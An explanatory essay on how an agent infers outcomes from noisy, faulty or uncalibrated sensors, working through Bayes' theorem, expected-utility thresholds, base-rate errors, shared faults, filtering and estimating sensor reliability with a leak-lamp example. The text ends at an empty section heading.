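# How an agent should infer outcomes from noisy and unreliable sensors

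## The agent, its sensors and the outcomes it cares about

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. In its standard form, an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a number, the utility, to each result its action might have. It then takes the action with the highest utility on average. Almost everything an agent knows about its surroundings reaches it through sensors, such as thermometers, warning lamps, medical tests, or a person's eyes and ears. Sensors are noisy, some are broken, and an agent can misread one that works. Decision theory and epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and reasonable belief, each cover part of how to get from what a sensor shows to a belief about the world, and from there to an action.

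According to the textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty*, the difficulty is that an agent might like its action to depend on what is true in the world, but it can base that action only on its memory and current observations.

Suppose a plant controller watches a lamp that signals leaks. Before it looks at the lamp, the probability of a leak is 0.1. The lamp shows red in 90% of leaks and in 5% of cases without a leak, and otherwise it shows green. Shutting the plant down incurs a loss of 30 whether or not there is a leak. An unattended leak incurs a loss of 100.

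### From the state to the outcome

The state is whether the pipe is leaking. The reading is what the lamp shows, and the registered reading is what the controller takes it to show. The registered reading changes the controller's belief, which guides an action. The action and the state together produce an outcome, such as a needless shutdown or a flooded hall.

Each link can fail. Random noise makes a working lamp show red in 5% of cases without a leak. A lamp with a jammed relay shows green whether or not the pipe is leaking, so checking it a hundred times gives no more information than checking it once. Glare on the panel can make a controller register green when the lamp is red. An action can also alter the sensor, as when somebody disconnects a lamp that keeps showing red.

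The first of these links failed in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve opened correctly to let off pressure but then stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so the staff did not know that cooling water was pouring out as steam. Even when alarms rang, they did not recognise a loss-of-coolant accident. The panel light for the valve showed whether the electric power that held it open was on, and that power had gone off. The light was apparently working and the operators read it correctly, but they wrongly took "power off" to mean "valve shut".

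They were wrong about the sensor model, which is the probability of each reading given each state. For a two-colour lamp, the model consists of two numbers, the hit rate (the probability of an alarm when the condition is present, here 0.9) and the false-alarm rate (the probability of an alarm when it is absent, here 0.05). *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) gives a slightly richer case, in which an office robot has a sensor for mail. In the mailroom, the sensor reports mail with probability 0.92 when there is some and 0.05 when there is none. Anywhere else, it always reports "no mail". A report of "no mail" is therefore good evidence in the mailroom but uninformative elsewhere, and a robot that ignored its own location would misjudge it. The paper's general model lets the probability of a reading depend on the agent's last action and the states before and after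 it.

What the agent counts as evidence also matters. In the textbook section *Probability*, a delivery robot with noisy sensors takes the pattern its sensor received as its evidence. If it concludes from this pattern that a person is in front of it, that conclusion may be false. On this account, the robot can be mistaken about the world, but it knows what information came in. It is a substantial assumption that the robot knows this, because it treats the reading received and the reading registered as the same thing. The calculations below use this assumption.

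### What a red lamp does to the probability of a leak

The agent's probability for a claim before it takes a reading into account is its prior, and its probability afterwards is its posterior. The likelihood is the probability of the reading on the supposition that the claim is true. From the prior and the sensor model the controller can fill in a probability for every combination of state and reading:

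| | Red | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| No leak | 0.045 | 0.855 | 0.900 |
| Total | 0.135 | 0.865 | 1.000 |

Now the lamp shows red. The usual rule for updating beliefs on evidence is conditionalization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks into steps. The controller first sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, which removes the green column. It then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor, here 1/0.135, so that they again sum to 1. The probability of a leak is now 0.667, and that of no leak is 0.333. The factor is the same for both remaining possibilities because red is true in both, so learning it gives no reason to shift the balance between them. "Leak and red" therefore remains twice as probable as "no leak and red".

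In symbols, with H for the claim, E for the evidence and P′ for the new probability,

P′(H) = P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is above zero.

Bayes' theorem rewrites the right-hand side in terms of the likelihood:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

For the two colours of the lamp this gives

P(leak | red) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) = 0.667

P(leak | green) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.855) = 0.01 / 0.865 ≈ 0.012.

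The rewriting is useful because the likelihood and the prior come from different sources. In an example from *Probability*, an electrician can describe how a light switch behaves when it works and when it has shorted, without knowing whether a particular switch is broken. The prior probability that it is broken depends on who made the switch and how old it is.

Using odds is quicker. The prior odds of a leak are 1 to 9. Red is 18 times as probable with a leak as without one (0.9/0.05), which is its likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.667.

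Bayes' theorem is arithmetic, but conditionalization is a claim about how an agent ought to change its mind, so it needs an argument. The best-known argument uses bets. Someone who gives a claim probability 0.75 and its negation 0.30 should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the buyer loses $5 whatever happens. This is called a Dutch Book argument, and David Lewis and Paul Teller extended it from probabilities held at one time to the way an agent revises them. Critics reply that a person who hates gambling may be very confident and still refuse the bet, and that the prospect of losing money is an odd reason for thinking a belief unreasonable. Briggs and Pettigrew instead argue for conditionalization on the basis of accuracy, meaning how close an agent's probabilities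 come to the truth.

Most of the objections collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concern the rule's rigidity. For example, in 1915 Einstein rightly became more confident in his new theory of gravity when he worked out that it entailed a long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but he had made no new observation to conditionalize on. The rule is also rigid in a way that bears more directly on sensors. Once the controller has conditionalized on "the lamp was red", that claim has probability 1, and no later use of the rule can lower it, even if the controller comes to suspect that it misread the lamp.

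The agent must also apply the rule to everything it has learned. If the lamp was red and flickering, the controller has to conditionalize on both facts, and the 0.667 above holds only if it saw only the colour.

### What the controller should do

A belief of 0.667 does not yet settle anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out a decision as acts, states that the agent does not control, and outcomes, and defines the expected utility of an act A as

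EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

the utility U of each outcome o, weighted by the probability of that outcome if the agent does A, and summed over all outcomes. The entry's example is an umbrella and a 0.6 chance of rain. With utilities of 5 for staying dry with an umbrella, 0 for getting wet and 10 for staying dry without one, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it 4. Change the utilities to 4, 2 and 8, which keeps their order, and leaving it wins by 4.4 to 4. So a bare ranking of outcomes from best to worst is too little. The agent needs to know how much worse one is than another.

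The controller's utilities are its costs with a minus sign:

| | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | −30 | −30 |
| Carry on | −100 | 0 |

If p is the controller's probability of a leak, shutting down has an expected utility of −30 and carrying on has one of −100p. Shutting down is therefore better when p is above 0.3, which is the action threshold. Without the lamp, p is 0.1, so the controller should carry on, with an expected utility of −10. If the lamp is red, carrying on has an expected utility of −66.7, so the controller should shut down. If the lamp is green, carrying on has an expected utility of about −1.2, so the controller should carry on.

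The threshold is well below one half, and a controller at p = 0.35 should shut down even though it thinks there is probably no leak. Acting as if the most likely outcome were certain is a mistake. *Probability* gives the example of a driver deciding whether to wear a seat belt. A driver who assumes there will be no accident leaves it off, and one who assumes there will be an accident stays at home, so neither assumption leads to wearing it.

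The calculation can use the same p for both acts here because shutting down neither causes nor cures the leak, and the choice gives the controller no extra information about the pipe. Decision theorists disagree about how to define expected utility when an act is evidence about the state. Their definitions agree when acts and states are independent, as in the lamp example, and each act has a definite outcome in each state.

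The costs in the table do not depend on the lamp's colour, so a leak in a running plant costs 100 whether the lamp is green or red. The colour matters only because it changes p. In Boutilier and colleagues' formal version of this distinction, an agent's policy can depend only on its observable history, the record of its observations and actions, while anyone judging its performance will generally look at the sequence of states and actions that actually occurred. A controller that valued green lamps for their own sake would have a different utility function, which it could satisfy by painting the lamp green.

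### Why "90% accurate" does not mean "90% likely"

When the lamp is red, the probability of a leak is about two in three. In 1,000 looks there are about 100 leaks, and the lamp turns red for 90 of them. It also turns red in 45 of the 900 looks without a leak. So a leak is present in 90 of the 135 looks that show red. Many people who hear that the lamp catches 90% of leaks will conclude that a red light makes a leak 90% likely. They confuse the share of leaks that turn the lamp red with the share of red lights that indicate a real leak, which the controller needs.

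Accuracy can be misleading. The lamp's colour matches the state in 94.5% of all looks, but a useless lamp stuck on green would still match it in 90%, because there is no leak 90% of the time.

The gap between the probability of a symptom given a condition and the probability of the condition given the symptom widens as the condition becomes rarer. In a lecture example from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 90% of people with flu have a sore throat, but only 9% of people with a sore throat have flu. In a University of Washington course example, 80% of people with meningitis have a stiff neck. A stiff neck raises the probability of meningitis 80-fold, but only from a prior of 0.0001 to 0.008.

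Neglecting the prior in this way is called the base-rate error, where the base rate is how common the condition is. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) gives the example of a search for artificial signals from space in which 10 signals out of a million are artificial and the detection algorithm recognises an artificial one with probability 0.999. If it also mislabels one natural signal in a thousand, it will flag about 10 artificial signals and 1,000 natural ones, so a flagged signal has about a 1% chance of being artificial. Engineers who look for damage in buildings and bridges risk the same error. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) attributes the error partly to intuition, since people expect a positive result from a seemingly accurate system to mean that the event is probable.

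When a condition is rare, whether an alarm can be trusted depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that a useful detector of computer intrusions needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high hit rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that the field still had no clear understanding of what "low" entails. By the odds calculation, an alarm is right at least half the time only if the false-alarm rate is no higher than the hit rate multiplied by the prior odds. With a hit rate of 0.9 and one intrusion in 10,000 events, that limit is about 9 in 100,000. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) reaches a similar limit for systems that flag people in a large population, where a flag becomes meaningless once the expected number of innocent people flagged far exceeds the expected number of true targets.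 Requiring more matches before flagging someone sharply reduces false flags, but requiring too many leaves almost nobody flagged.

The base rate can also reverse the controller's decision. If the same lamp is used in a newer plant where the probability of a leak is 0.01, the probability of a leak when the lamp is red is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 0.15. This is below the threshold of 0.3, so the controller should keep the plant running even when the lamp is red. The decision changes at a prior of about 0.023.

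All of these figures depend on the controller knowing the lamp's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and correctly recognising when the lamp is red. Under those assumptions, the first question is what the agent should believe, which becomes harder to answer once readings accumulate and the lamp may have failed. The second is what the agent should do when the sensor model, or the reading itself, is in doubt. The third is how to act. A controller can use a threshold of 0.3 to choose between shutting down and carrying on, but a real one can usually send someone to look at the pipe first.

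## Updating when the sensor's error and failure rates are known

A plant can have more than one leak lamp, and a controller can look at the same lamp more than once. The odds form of Bayes' theorem combines the readings by multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of reading 1 × likelihood ratio of reading 2 × …

Suppose a second lamp of the same kind watches the pipe, and both show red. Each red has a likelihood ratio of 18, so the odds of a leak are 18 × 18 / 9 = 36 to 1, a probability of 0.973. A green lamp multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, so one red and one green leave a probability of about 0.17. That is below the threshold of 0.3, so a second lamp can reverse a decision to shut down. (Whether a second reading is worth its price depends on what is at stake.)

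Multiplying is correct only if the readings are independent given the state. Once the controller knows whether there is a leak, the colour of one lamp must tell it nothing more about the colour of the other:

P(both red | leak) = P(first red | leak) × P(second red | leak),

and likewise when there is no leak. The two lamps will still agree more often than chance, because both respond to the pipe. Seeing the first lamp red raises the probability that the second is red from 0.135 to about 0.62. The assumption is that the pipe is the only thing that makes them agree.

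### When the lamps share a fault

Lamps on one panel often share a power supply. Suppose that with probability 0.02 a short circuit turns every lamp on the panel red, whatever the state of the pipe, and that the lamps are otherwise independent. For two lamps,

P(both red | leak) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.81 = 0.814

P(both red | no leak) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 = 0.0225.

The likelihood ratio drops from 324 to about 36, and the probability of a leak drops from 0.973 to 0.80. Short circuits are rare, but two working lamps give a false alarm together even more rarely, only once in 400 looks, so short circuits cause most of the double reds that occur without a leak.

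Adding lamps does not help for long. This is what the controller should believe when every lamp is red:

| Lamps, all red | Leak, ignoring the shared fault | Leak, allowing for it | Short circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.973 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 5 | above 0.999 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
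| 50 | above 0.999 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

A working lamp misses one leak in ten, so a real leak should leave about two lamps in twenty green, and a short circuit is a better explanation for twenty reds. If 27 or more lamps are all red, the probability of a leak is below 0.3, and the controller should keep the plant running. A single green lamp rules out a short circuit, which would have turned every lamp red. With four lamps, the probability of a leak is therefore 0.986 if three are red and one is green, but only 0.79 if all four are red.

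*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect. Its simplest case is an imaginary Roman pot that is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A test for a trace element points to the wrong country 30% of the time, so the laboratory repeats it. However, one pot in a hundred comes from a workshop that added the element during manufacture, and such a pot tests positive 90% of the time wherever it was made. If every test is positive, the probability of British origin rises to about 0.95 after five tests, then falls back towards 0.5 because a longer unbroken run of positives suggests contamination.

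The paper applies the same model to police identity parades, using witness error rates from a published experiment. Witnesses missed the real culprit 48% of the time and, by the paper's estimate, picked an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. The paper then adds bias, using illustrative figures. If 1% of parades are so biased that nine witnesses in ten pick the suspect regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses brings the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The paper connects this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant whom all the judges condemned. The comparison is loose because judges confer, as the paper acknowledges.

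A third application, which needs no guess about human bias, is cryptographic software that checks whether a number is prime. The software often uses a randomised test that detects a composite number at least 75% of the time, and repeats it until the calculated chance of error is below 2⁻¹²⁸. Gunn and colleagues estimate that a particular bit of the program, stored in ordinary memory, has a 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ probability of flipping over a month. If that flip makes the program accept every number, repeating the test cannot bring the error rate below this figure, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended one. The remedy is to use error-correcting memory.

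How far confidence falls depends on what the sensor does once it has failed. In the pot example, a contaminated sample carries no information about its origin, so confidence returns to where it began. If 80% of contaminated pots were British, confidence would settle at 0.8. If the test still worked on contaminated pots, but less well, confidence would dip and then climb back towards certainty as the laboratory gathered more results from a test it now knew to be poor. A rule such as "act when the probability from the alarms is high enough" is unsafe if the calculation of that probability left out the shared fault. Gunn and colleagues suggest adding an upper limit on agreement in such cases.

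### Tracking a state that changes

So far the pipe's condition has stayed the same while the controller took readings. Over hours or days, though, a sound pipe can spring a leak, and the controller may send a repair crew. The standard model for such changes is the partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a reading that depends on the new state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state, the past doesn't help predict the future. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this is a property of the model rather than of the system. If it fails, the modeller can restore it by including more information in the state.

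The agent's probabilities over the possible states at a given time are its belief state, b. It updates b in two steps. The prediction step carries the old belief through the action a, before the new reading arrives:

b⁻(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s), summed over the old states s.

The correction step then applies Bayes' theorem:

b′(s′) = P(reading | s′) × b⁻(s′) / P(reading),

where P(reading) is the sum of the numerator over all states s′.

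Suppose an intact pipe has a 1% chance of springing a leak each hour, and leaks do not close by themselves. After seeing a red lamp, the controller puts the probability of a leak at 0.667. An hour later, before it checks the lamp again, the prediction step gives 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.01 = 0.67. If the lamp is now green, the correction step lowers this to 0.18. If the controller had sent a crew that repairs four out of five leaks, the prediction would have been about 0.14 before the controller checked the lamp.

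Old evidence counts for less when the state being sensed can change. *Probabilistic Reasoning over Time* (Russell and Norvig, 2002) uses the example of a guard in an underground installation who infers the weather from whether the director arrives with an umbrella. The director carries one on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry days, and the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.7. If rain and no rain start out equally likely, the first umbrella raises the probability of rain to 0.818. The weather may change overnight, so the probability of rain on the second day is 0.627 until a second umbrella raises it to 0.883. If the weather never changed, two umbrellas would have raised it to 0.953. If the guard stops seeing the director, the probability of rain gradually returns to one half.

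In *The Bayesian Agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, royf (2012) argues that an agent can keep only a belief state instead of every reading. The list of past readings contains everything the agent has learned, but it grows without limit. The belief state summarizes that list without losing any information about the present state, and the agent can compute it from the previous belief state and the newest reading. By the Markov assumption, the past affects the future only through the present state, so whatever the summary leaves out cannot help predict the result of any later action. Two agents with the same belief state, objective and time remaining therefore have no reason to choose differently, even if their histories differ.

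In the comments, Richard Kennaway objected that nobody has given the agent the sensor model or the laws by which the state changes, both of which the formula needs. royf replied that the designer can build them into the update rule and treat anything the designer does not know, such as the wind speed at a landing site on Mars, as part of the hidden state. This works when the designer has at least a prior for the unknown quantity. The designer can treat an unknown hit rate the same way, though learning it brings its own difficulties.

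### Weighting a reading by its precision

Many sensors report a number rather than a colour. If the agent's belief about a quantity follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and the sensor adds Gaussian noise, the correction step reduces to a weighted average. The weights are precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance:

new mean = (predicted precision × predicted mean + sensor precision × reading) / (predicted precision + sensor precision)

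new precision = predicted precision + sensor precision.

In an example from Russell and Norvig, the belief starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The quantity then drifts at random with a standard deviation of 2, and a sensor with a standard deviation of 1 reads 2.5. The variances of the belief and the drift add, so the prediction has variance 1 + 4 = 5 and precision (the inverse of variance) 0.2, while the sensor has precision 1. The new mean is 2.5/1.2, or about 2.08, and the new standard deviation is about 0.91. The reading gets five sixths of the weight because the drift made the prediction much less precise than the sensor. If the sensor had a standard deviation of 3, the same reading would move the mean only to about 0.89.

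The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track aircraft and missiles, repeats this calculation at every step and extends it to several quantities at once. The new precision does not depend on the reading, which matters a great deal when sensors break. If the sensor in the example had read 250, the new mean would be about 208 and the standard deviation would still be 0.91. An engineer would immediately suspect the sensor, but the Gaussian model cannot represent a sensor failure because it treats every error as a draw from the same bell curve. The sensible conclusion is that either the quantity is near 250 or the sensor has failed and the quantity is still near 0, and a single bell curve cannot express both possibilities.

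### Adding a fault variable

Suppose the lamp is stuck on red and the controller's model doesn't allow for sensor failure. If the controller reads the lamp three times and treats the readings as independent, it calculates odds of 18 × 18 × 18 / 9 = 648 to 1 in favour of a leak. But a stuck lamp shows red whether or not there is a leak, so the readings provide no evidence either way. Anyone who knew about the fault would still put the probability of a leak at 0.1 and keep the plant running.

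An agent can account for sensor failure by including a fault variable in its model, which represents whether the sensor is working and is not observed directly. The agent calculates the probability of the reading for each value of this variable, then averages these probabilities, weighted by how likely each value is. royf describes 100 recording studios, each in use on half of all days, with a red light outside that signals a session. At one studio the signal is reversed. A visitor who knows that one signal is reversed, but not which one, should assign a probability of 0.99 to a session being on after seeing a red light. If the visitor knows that this is the studio with the reversed signal, the red light should make them certain that no session is on.

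For a single look, a fault variable only adjusts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. If the leak lamp has a 2% chance of showing red regardless of the pipe, the rates become 0.902 and 0.069, and one red reading gives a leak a probability of 0.59. For repeated looks, the result depends heavily on whether the fault lasts. If the fault occurs independently at each look with probability 0.02, every red reading multiplies the odds of a leak by about 13, and three give odds of 248 to 1. If a faulty lamp stays faulty, all three looks share the fault, as with three lamps on one shorted panel, and the odds are only about 4 to 1. Two lamps that fail equally often can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust, and the controller cannot tell from the failure rate alone which kind it has.

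Russell and Norvig contrast two sensor models using a robot's battery meter, which reads from 0 (empty) to 5 (full). The meter has shown 5 for twenty steps and then shows 0 twice before it returns to 5. If the model allows only small Gaussian errors, a sudden drop from full to empty explains the first 0 better than a meter error does, even though such a drop is improbable. At the second 0, the robot is convinced that its battery is empty. They fix this with a transient failure model, in which the meter shows 0 with probability 0.03 even when the battery is full. As long as the predicted probability of an empty battery is well below 0.03, a single 0 hardly changes the estimate.

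That model fails if the meter keeps showing 0. By the fifth 0 in a row, according to the chapter, the robot is again convinced that the battery is empty. Russell and Norvig therefore add a variable for whether the meter is broken. The meter breaks with probability 0.001 at each step, stays broken, and from then on always shows 0. With this variable, the probability that the meter is broken rises markedly at the second 0 and is soon close to 1. If the meter shows 5 again, that probability drops to zero, since a broken meter cannot show 5.

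These claims can be checked by hand with one more figure, the chance that a full battery goes flat in a single step. If it is one in a million, and an empty battery always produces a 0, the results are:

| Zeros in a row | Battery empty, transient model | Meter broken, with fault variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.56 | above 0.99 |
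| 5 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

With the fault variable, the probability of an empty battery never gets much above 0.001. This agrees with the chapter's description, but it depends heavily on the assumed one-in-a-million chance that a battery goes flat without warning in a given step. A broken meter and an empty battery both produce zeros indefinitely, so which explanation is more probable depends on which event is more common. If batteries went flat without warning once in a hundred steps, the same five zeros would make an empty battery about ten times as probable as a broken meter.

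Once the robot has concluded that the meter is broken, it stops using the readings to estimate the battery's charge. It has only the prediction step left, so it has to assume that the battery is running down at the normal rate. Its estimate gets less certain with time, as it should without a working meter.

An intermittent fault, such as a loose contact, comes and goes, so it falls between an occasional bad reading and a permanent failure. De Kleer, Kuhn and colleagues (2009) write in *Continuously estimating persistent and intermittent failure probabilities* that almost all earlier work on model-based diagnosis had dealt with persistent faults, although intermittent ones are among the hardest to diagnose. Their example is a printer that produces one blank page in a thousand. *Diagnosing Intermittent and Persistent Faults using Static Bayesian Networks* extends a diagnosis program that had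 handled only persistent faults, and reports experiments on data from an electrical power test bed.

### Noisy sensing in a logical language

Some kinds of incomplete knowledge, such as "one of these two valves is open" or "every pump of this type has a certain defect", are awkward to express in probability tables but easy to express in logic. In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque add noisy sensors to a logical language in which a situation is a complete history of actions.

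One approach treats a noisy measurement as an action whose details the agent does not control. For a position sensor, each basic action pairs a reading x with a true position y. The agent can only switch the sensor on. It then sees x but not y, so it cannot distinguish between actions that share the same x. Each situation the agent considers possible has a weight. After a measurement, the weight of each successor situation is the weight of the situation before it multiplied by the likelihood of the action that connects them. The agent's degree of belief in a claim is the share of the total weight held by situations in which the claim is true.

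For an ordinary sensor, one that leaves the world unchanged and whose reading depends only on the quantity it measures, Bacchus and colleagues prove that this gives the same answer as conditionalization. In their example, a robot believes with probability 1/2 that it is at position 10 and with probability 1/8 each that it is at 8, 9, 11 or 12. Its sensor is right half the time, one too low a quarter of the time, and one too high a quarter of the time. After a reading of 11, position 10 is still the most probable, at 4/7, against 2/7 for position 11. A second reading of 11 makes the two positions equally probable, at 4/9 each. Moving makes the robot less certain of its position. Later in the example, the robot gives position 11 a probability of 8/13. A noisy step forward and a noisy step back lower this to about 0.33, and one more reading of 11 raises it to 0.58.

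The logical version makes explicit what the agent has learned. Suppose a room may or may not contain a book and its light may be on or off, with all four combinations equally likely. A camera detects the book only when the light is on. If the agent conditionalizes on what it learned, "the camera detected a book", it concludes that the light is on. If it conditionalized on "there is a book" instead, the probability that the light is on would stay at 1/2. Because a situation contains the whole history, the language can also describe a sensor whose reading depends on its earlier readings, which the simple product of likelihood ratios cannot do.

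A logic that treats every reading as accurate cannot recover from a false one. Ma, Liu and Miller (2012), in *Belief change with noisy sensing in the situation calculus*, describe an agent in a dark room that considers two situations possible, the true one and another in which the light is on. One false "light on" reading permanently rules out the true situation. When an accurate sensor then reports which room the agent is in, no remaining situation fits both readings, and the agent can't reason any further. Their method instead keeps every situation and gives each a number, lower for more plausible situations, which rises when the situation conflicts with a reading. They prove that if false readings are rare and a series of accurate ones would identify the true situation, the agent's beliefs are right almost all the time in the long run.

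An agent can update ranks without knowing any error probabilities, but ranks discard information that the controller needs. The penalty for a mismatch is larger than any difference in the starting ranks, so the first red lamp would make a leak the more plausible situation however rare leaks are. An agent that follows this rule therefore repeats the base-rate error. The controller also cannot compare a rank with a threshold of 0.3.

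### Can an agent store all these probabilities?

A two-colour lamp needs only two numbers, but a camera can need far more. In *The Need for an Epistemology*, Pollock considers a planetary rover with a very crude visual system of 100 pixels in three colours, which makes 300 variables. If each variable can be on or off and all of them bear on some fact about the surroundings, a full table needs 2³⁰⁰ probabilities, about 10⁹⁰. Pollock puts the number of elementary particles in the universe at 10⁷⁸, so the rover cannot look up the probability of soft ground given the raw pattern on its sensor.

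Pollock's alternative is defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until the agent finds a reason against it. The rover processes the raw signal into an image of objects and takes the image at face value. If the sand looks red, the rover concludes that it is red, unless it knows something that undermines the conclusion, such as that the setting sun makes everything look red.

A model doesn't need a table listing the probability of every combination of sensor readings if the readings are independent given the state. If 300 lamps are independent given whether there is a leak, the model needs only 600 numbers, two for each lamp, and a shared short circuit adds only a few more. Such models are called factored because they break a large table into small ones. Russell and Norvig compare the two approaches for a system with 20 yes-or-no state variables, each of which depends on three variables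 at the previous step. The factored model has 20 × 8 = 160 probabilities, while the full transition table has 2⁴⁰, about a trillion.

Pollock anticipates this and doubts that real problems break up so neatly. Even if only one probability in a trillion had to be written down, he says, 10⁷⁸ would remain. In his example, 300 blocks sit on a table and half are greasy, but nobody knows which. Each block has a button that costs $2 to push and makes a robot arm try to remove the block. Each block removed earns $100. The arm always succeeds with a clean block and succeeds with a greasy one 10% of the time. People see immediately that with 300 turns they should push every button once. Yet according to Pollock, no Bayesian network, the standard kind of factored model, can represent the problem compactly. Greasiness affects whether a block stays on the table, and whether it stays affects the probability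 that it is greasy, so the arrows would form a loop, which such networks forbid.

This argument looks mistaken. An arrow in a network runs from the state to the reading, as Russell and Norvig explain, but inference can run the other way without a second arrow. One arrow from "greasy" to "still on the table" is enough, just as one arrow from the leak to the lamp lets the controller infer the leak from the lamp. If exactly half of the blocks are greasy, what happens to one block carries information about the others, but a running count of greasy blocks captures that with a modest number of extra entries.

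Pollock's worry has more force when it is about computation. Boutilier and colleagues note that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. A factored model does not remove this problem once readings arrive, because a reading generally ties together variables that were independent beforehand. A row of zeros, for example, links the battery's state to the meter's. Russell and Norvig accept that the belief state usually stops being factored for this reason, and that the computation needed for an exact update grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Lascarides calls this a major problem in the Edinburgh lecture slides *Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, but adds that approximate methods work well in practice.

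One such method, particle filtering, replaces the belief state with a few thousand sample states, drops those that fit the readings badly and copies those that fit well. It takes little computation, but a limited sample can miss rare faults. If a meter breaks with probability 0.001 per step, about one of 1,000 samples will contain the break at the step where it happens, and more than a third of the time none will.

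The factored model is also small because of independence assumptions, and a wrong one can do serious harm, as the shorted panel showed. Pollock's rover has a further problem that no compact way of storing probabilities solves. The rover was sent to explore a planet because little is known about the planet, so its designers cannot supply most of the probabilities in advance, including how reliably sand colour indicates soft ground. The rover has to learn that from the same sensors it is trying to interpret.

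## Learning how reliable a sensor is while using it

An agent that does not know a sensor's error rates can estimate them by comparing past readings with what later turned out to be true. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, call this outcome-based updating. If the agent never finds out what was true, it can still judge each reading by how well it fits what the agent already believes, which they call expectation-based updating. Most people do this without thinking. When a stranger tells them that the Earth is flat, they trust the stranger less, without looking anything up.

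### Checking readings against known outcomes

Suppose the controller has a record of 220 times when a crew opened the pipe right after someone checked the lamp. The crew found a leak 20 times, and the lamp had been red for 18 of those. The lamp had also been red 10 of the 200 times the pipe was sound.

The usual way to turn such counts into an estimate is the beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The height of the curve at x is proportional to x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). If the agent's uncertainty about a rate has this shape, each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. Starting from α = β = 1, which treats every rate as equally likely, the controller gets

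estimated hit rate = (1 + 18) / (2 + 20) = 0.864

estimated false-alarm rate = (1 + 10) / (2 + 200) = 0.054.

A red lamp now has a likelihood ratio of about 16 and raises the probability of a leak from 0.1 to 0.64, close to the 0.667 that the controller would reach if it knew the rates exactly.

Only the means matter for a single reading, but the spread of the distribution also matters for several readings of the same pipe, because the unknown rate is the same each time. If the crew had checked only two sound pipes and the lamp had been green for both, the estimated false-alarm rate would be 0.25. The probability of two false alarms in a row would then be 0.1, well above 0.25² = 0.0625, because the first false alarm is evidence of a bad lamp, which makes a second more likely.

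The starting values of α and β matter most when the record is short. If the lamp had given no false alarm in 50 checks of a sound pipe, the raw frequency would be zero. Taken as the false-alarm rate, that would make one red lamp proof of a leak. The beta estimate is 1/52, or about 0.02. Very low rates take many observations to establish. The intrusion detector that needed a false-alarm rate below 9 in 100,000 would have to process about 11,000 harmless events without a false alarm before the estimate fell that low.

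The record must also include checks made when the lamp was green. A controller that sends the crew only after a red lamp learns how often red means a leak, but it never records the leaks that the lamp missed. How often red means a leak also depends on the base rate, so that figure would not carry over to the newer plant, where leaks are ten times rarer.

Outcome-based updating treats outcomes as certain. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) point out that this invites a regress, since the agent also needs some reason to trust the final observation. They note that nobody observes a pregnancy directly, only a belly and later a baby. They still distinguish tests from outcomes, because a test of unknown quality clearly differs from an outcome that counts as known by ordinary standards. However, checking outcomes imperfectly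 biases the estimate of the sensor's reliability. If the crew overlooks one leak in ten, a perfect lamp will seem to give false alarms on about 1.1% of the pipes that the crew passes as sound.

Some methods rank the sources without estimating their error rates. *Optimization with Multi-sourced Information and Unknown Reliability* (2025) describes an agent that combines forecasts from several data sources. After each event, the agent raises its trust in the source with the smallest error by a fixed step and lowers its trust in the source with the largest. If one forecast misses by 2 and the other by 1, the agent shifts trust from the first source to the second. This rule takes little compute and needs no sensor model, but it raises trust in the better of two bad sources as much as in the better of two good ones.

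### A sensor that is either perfect or random

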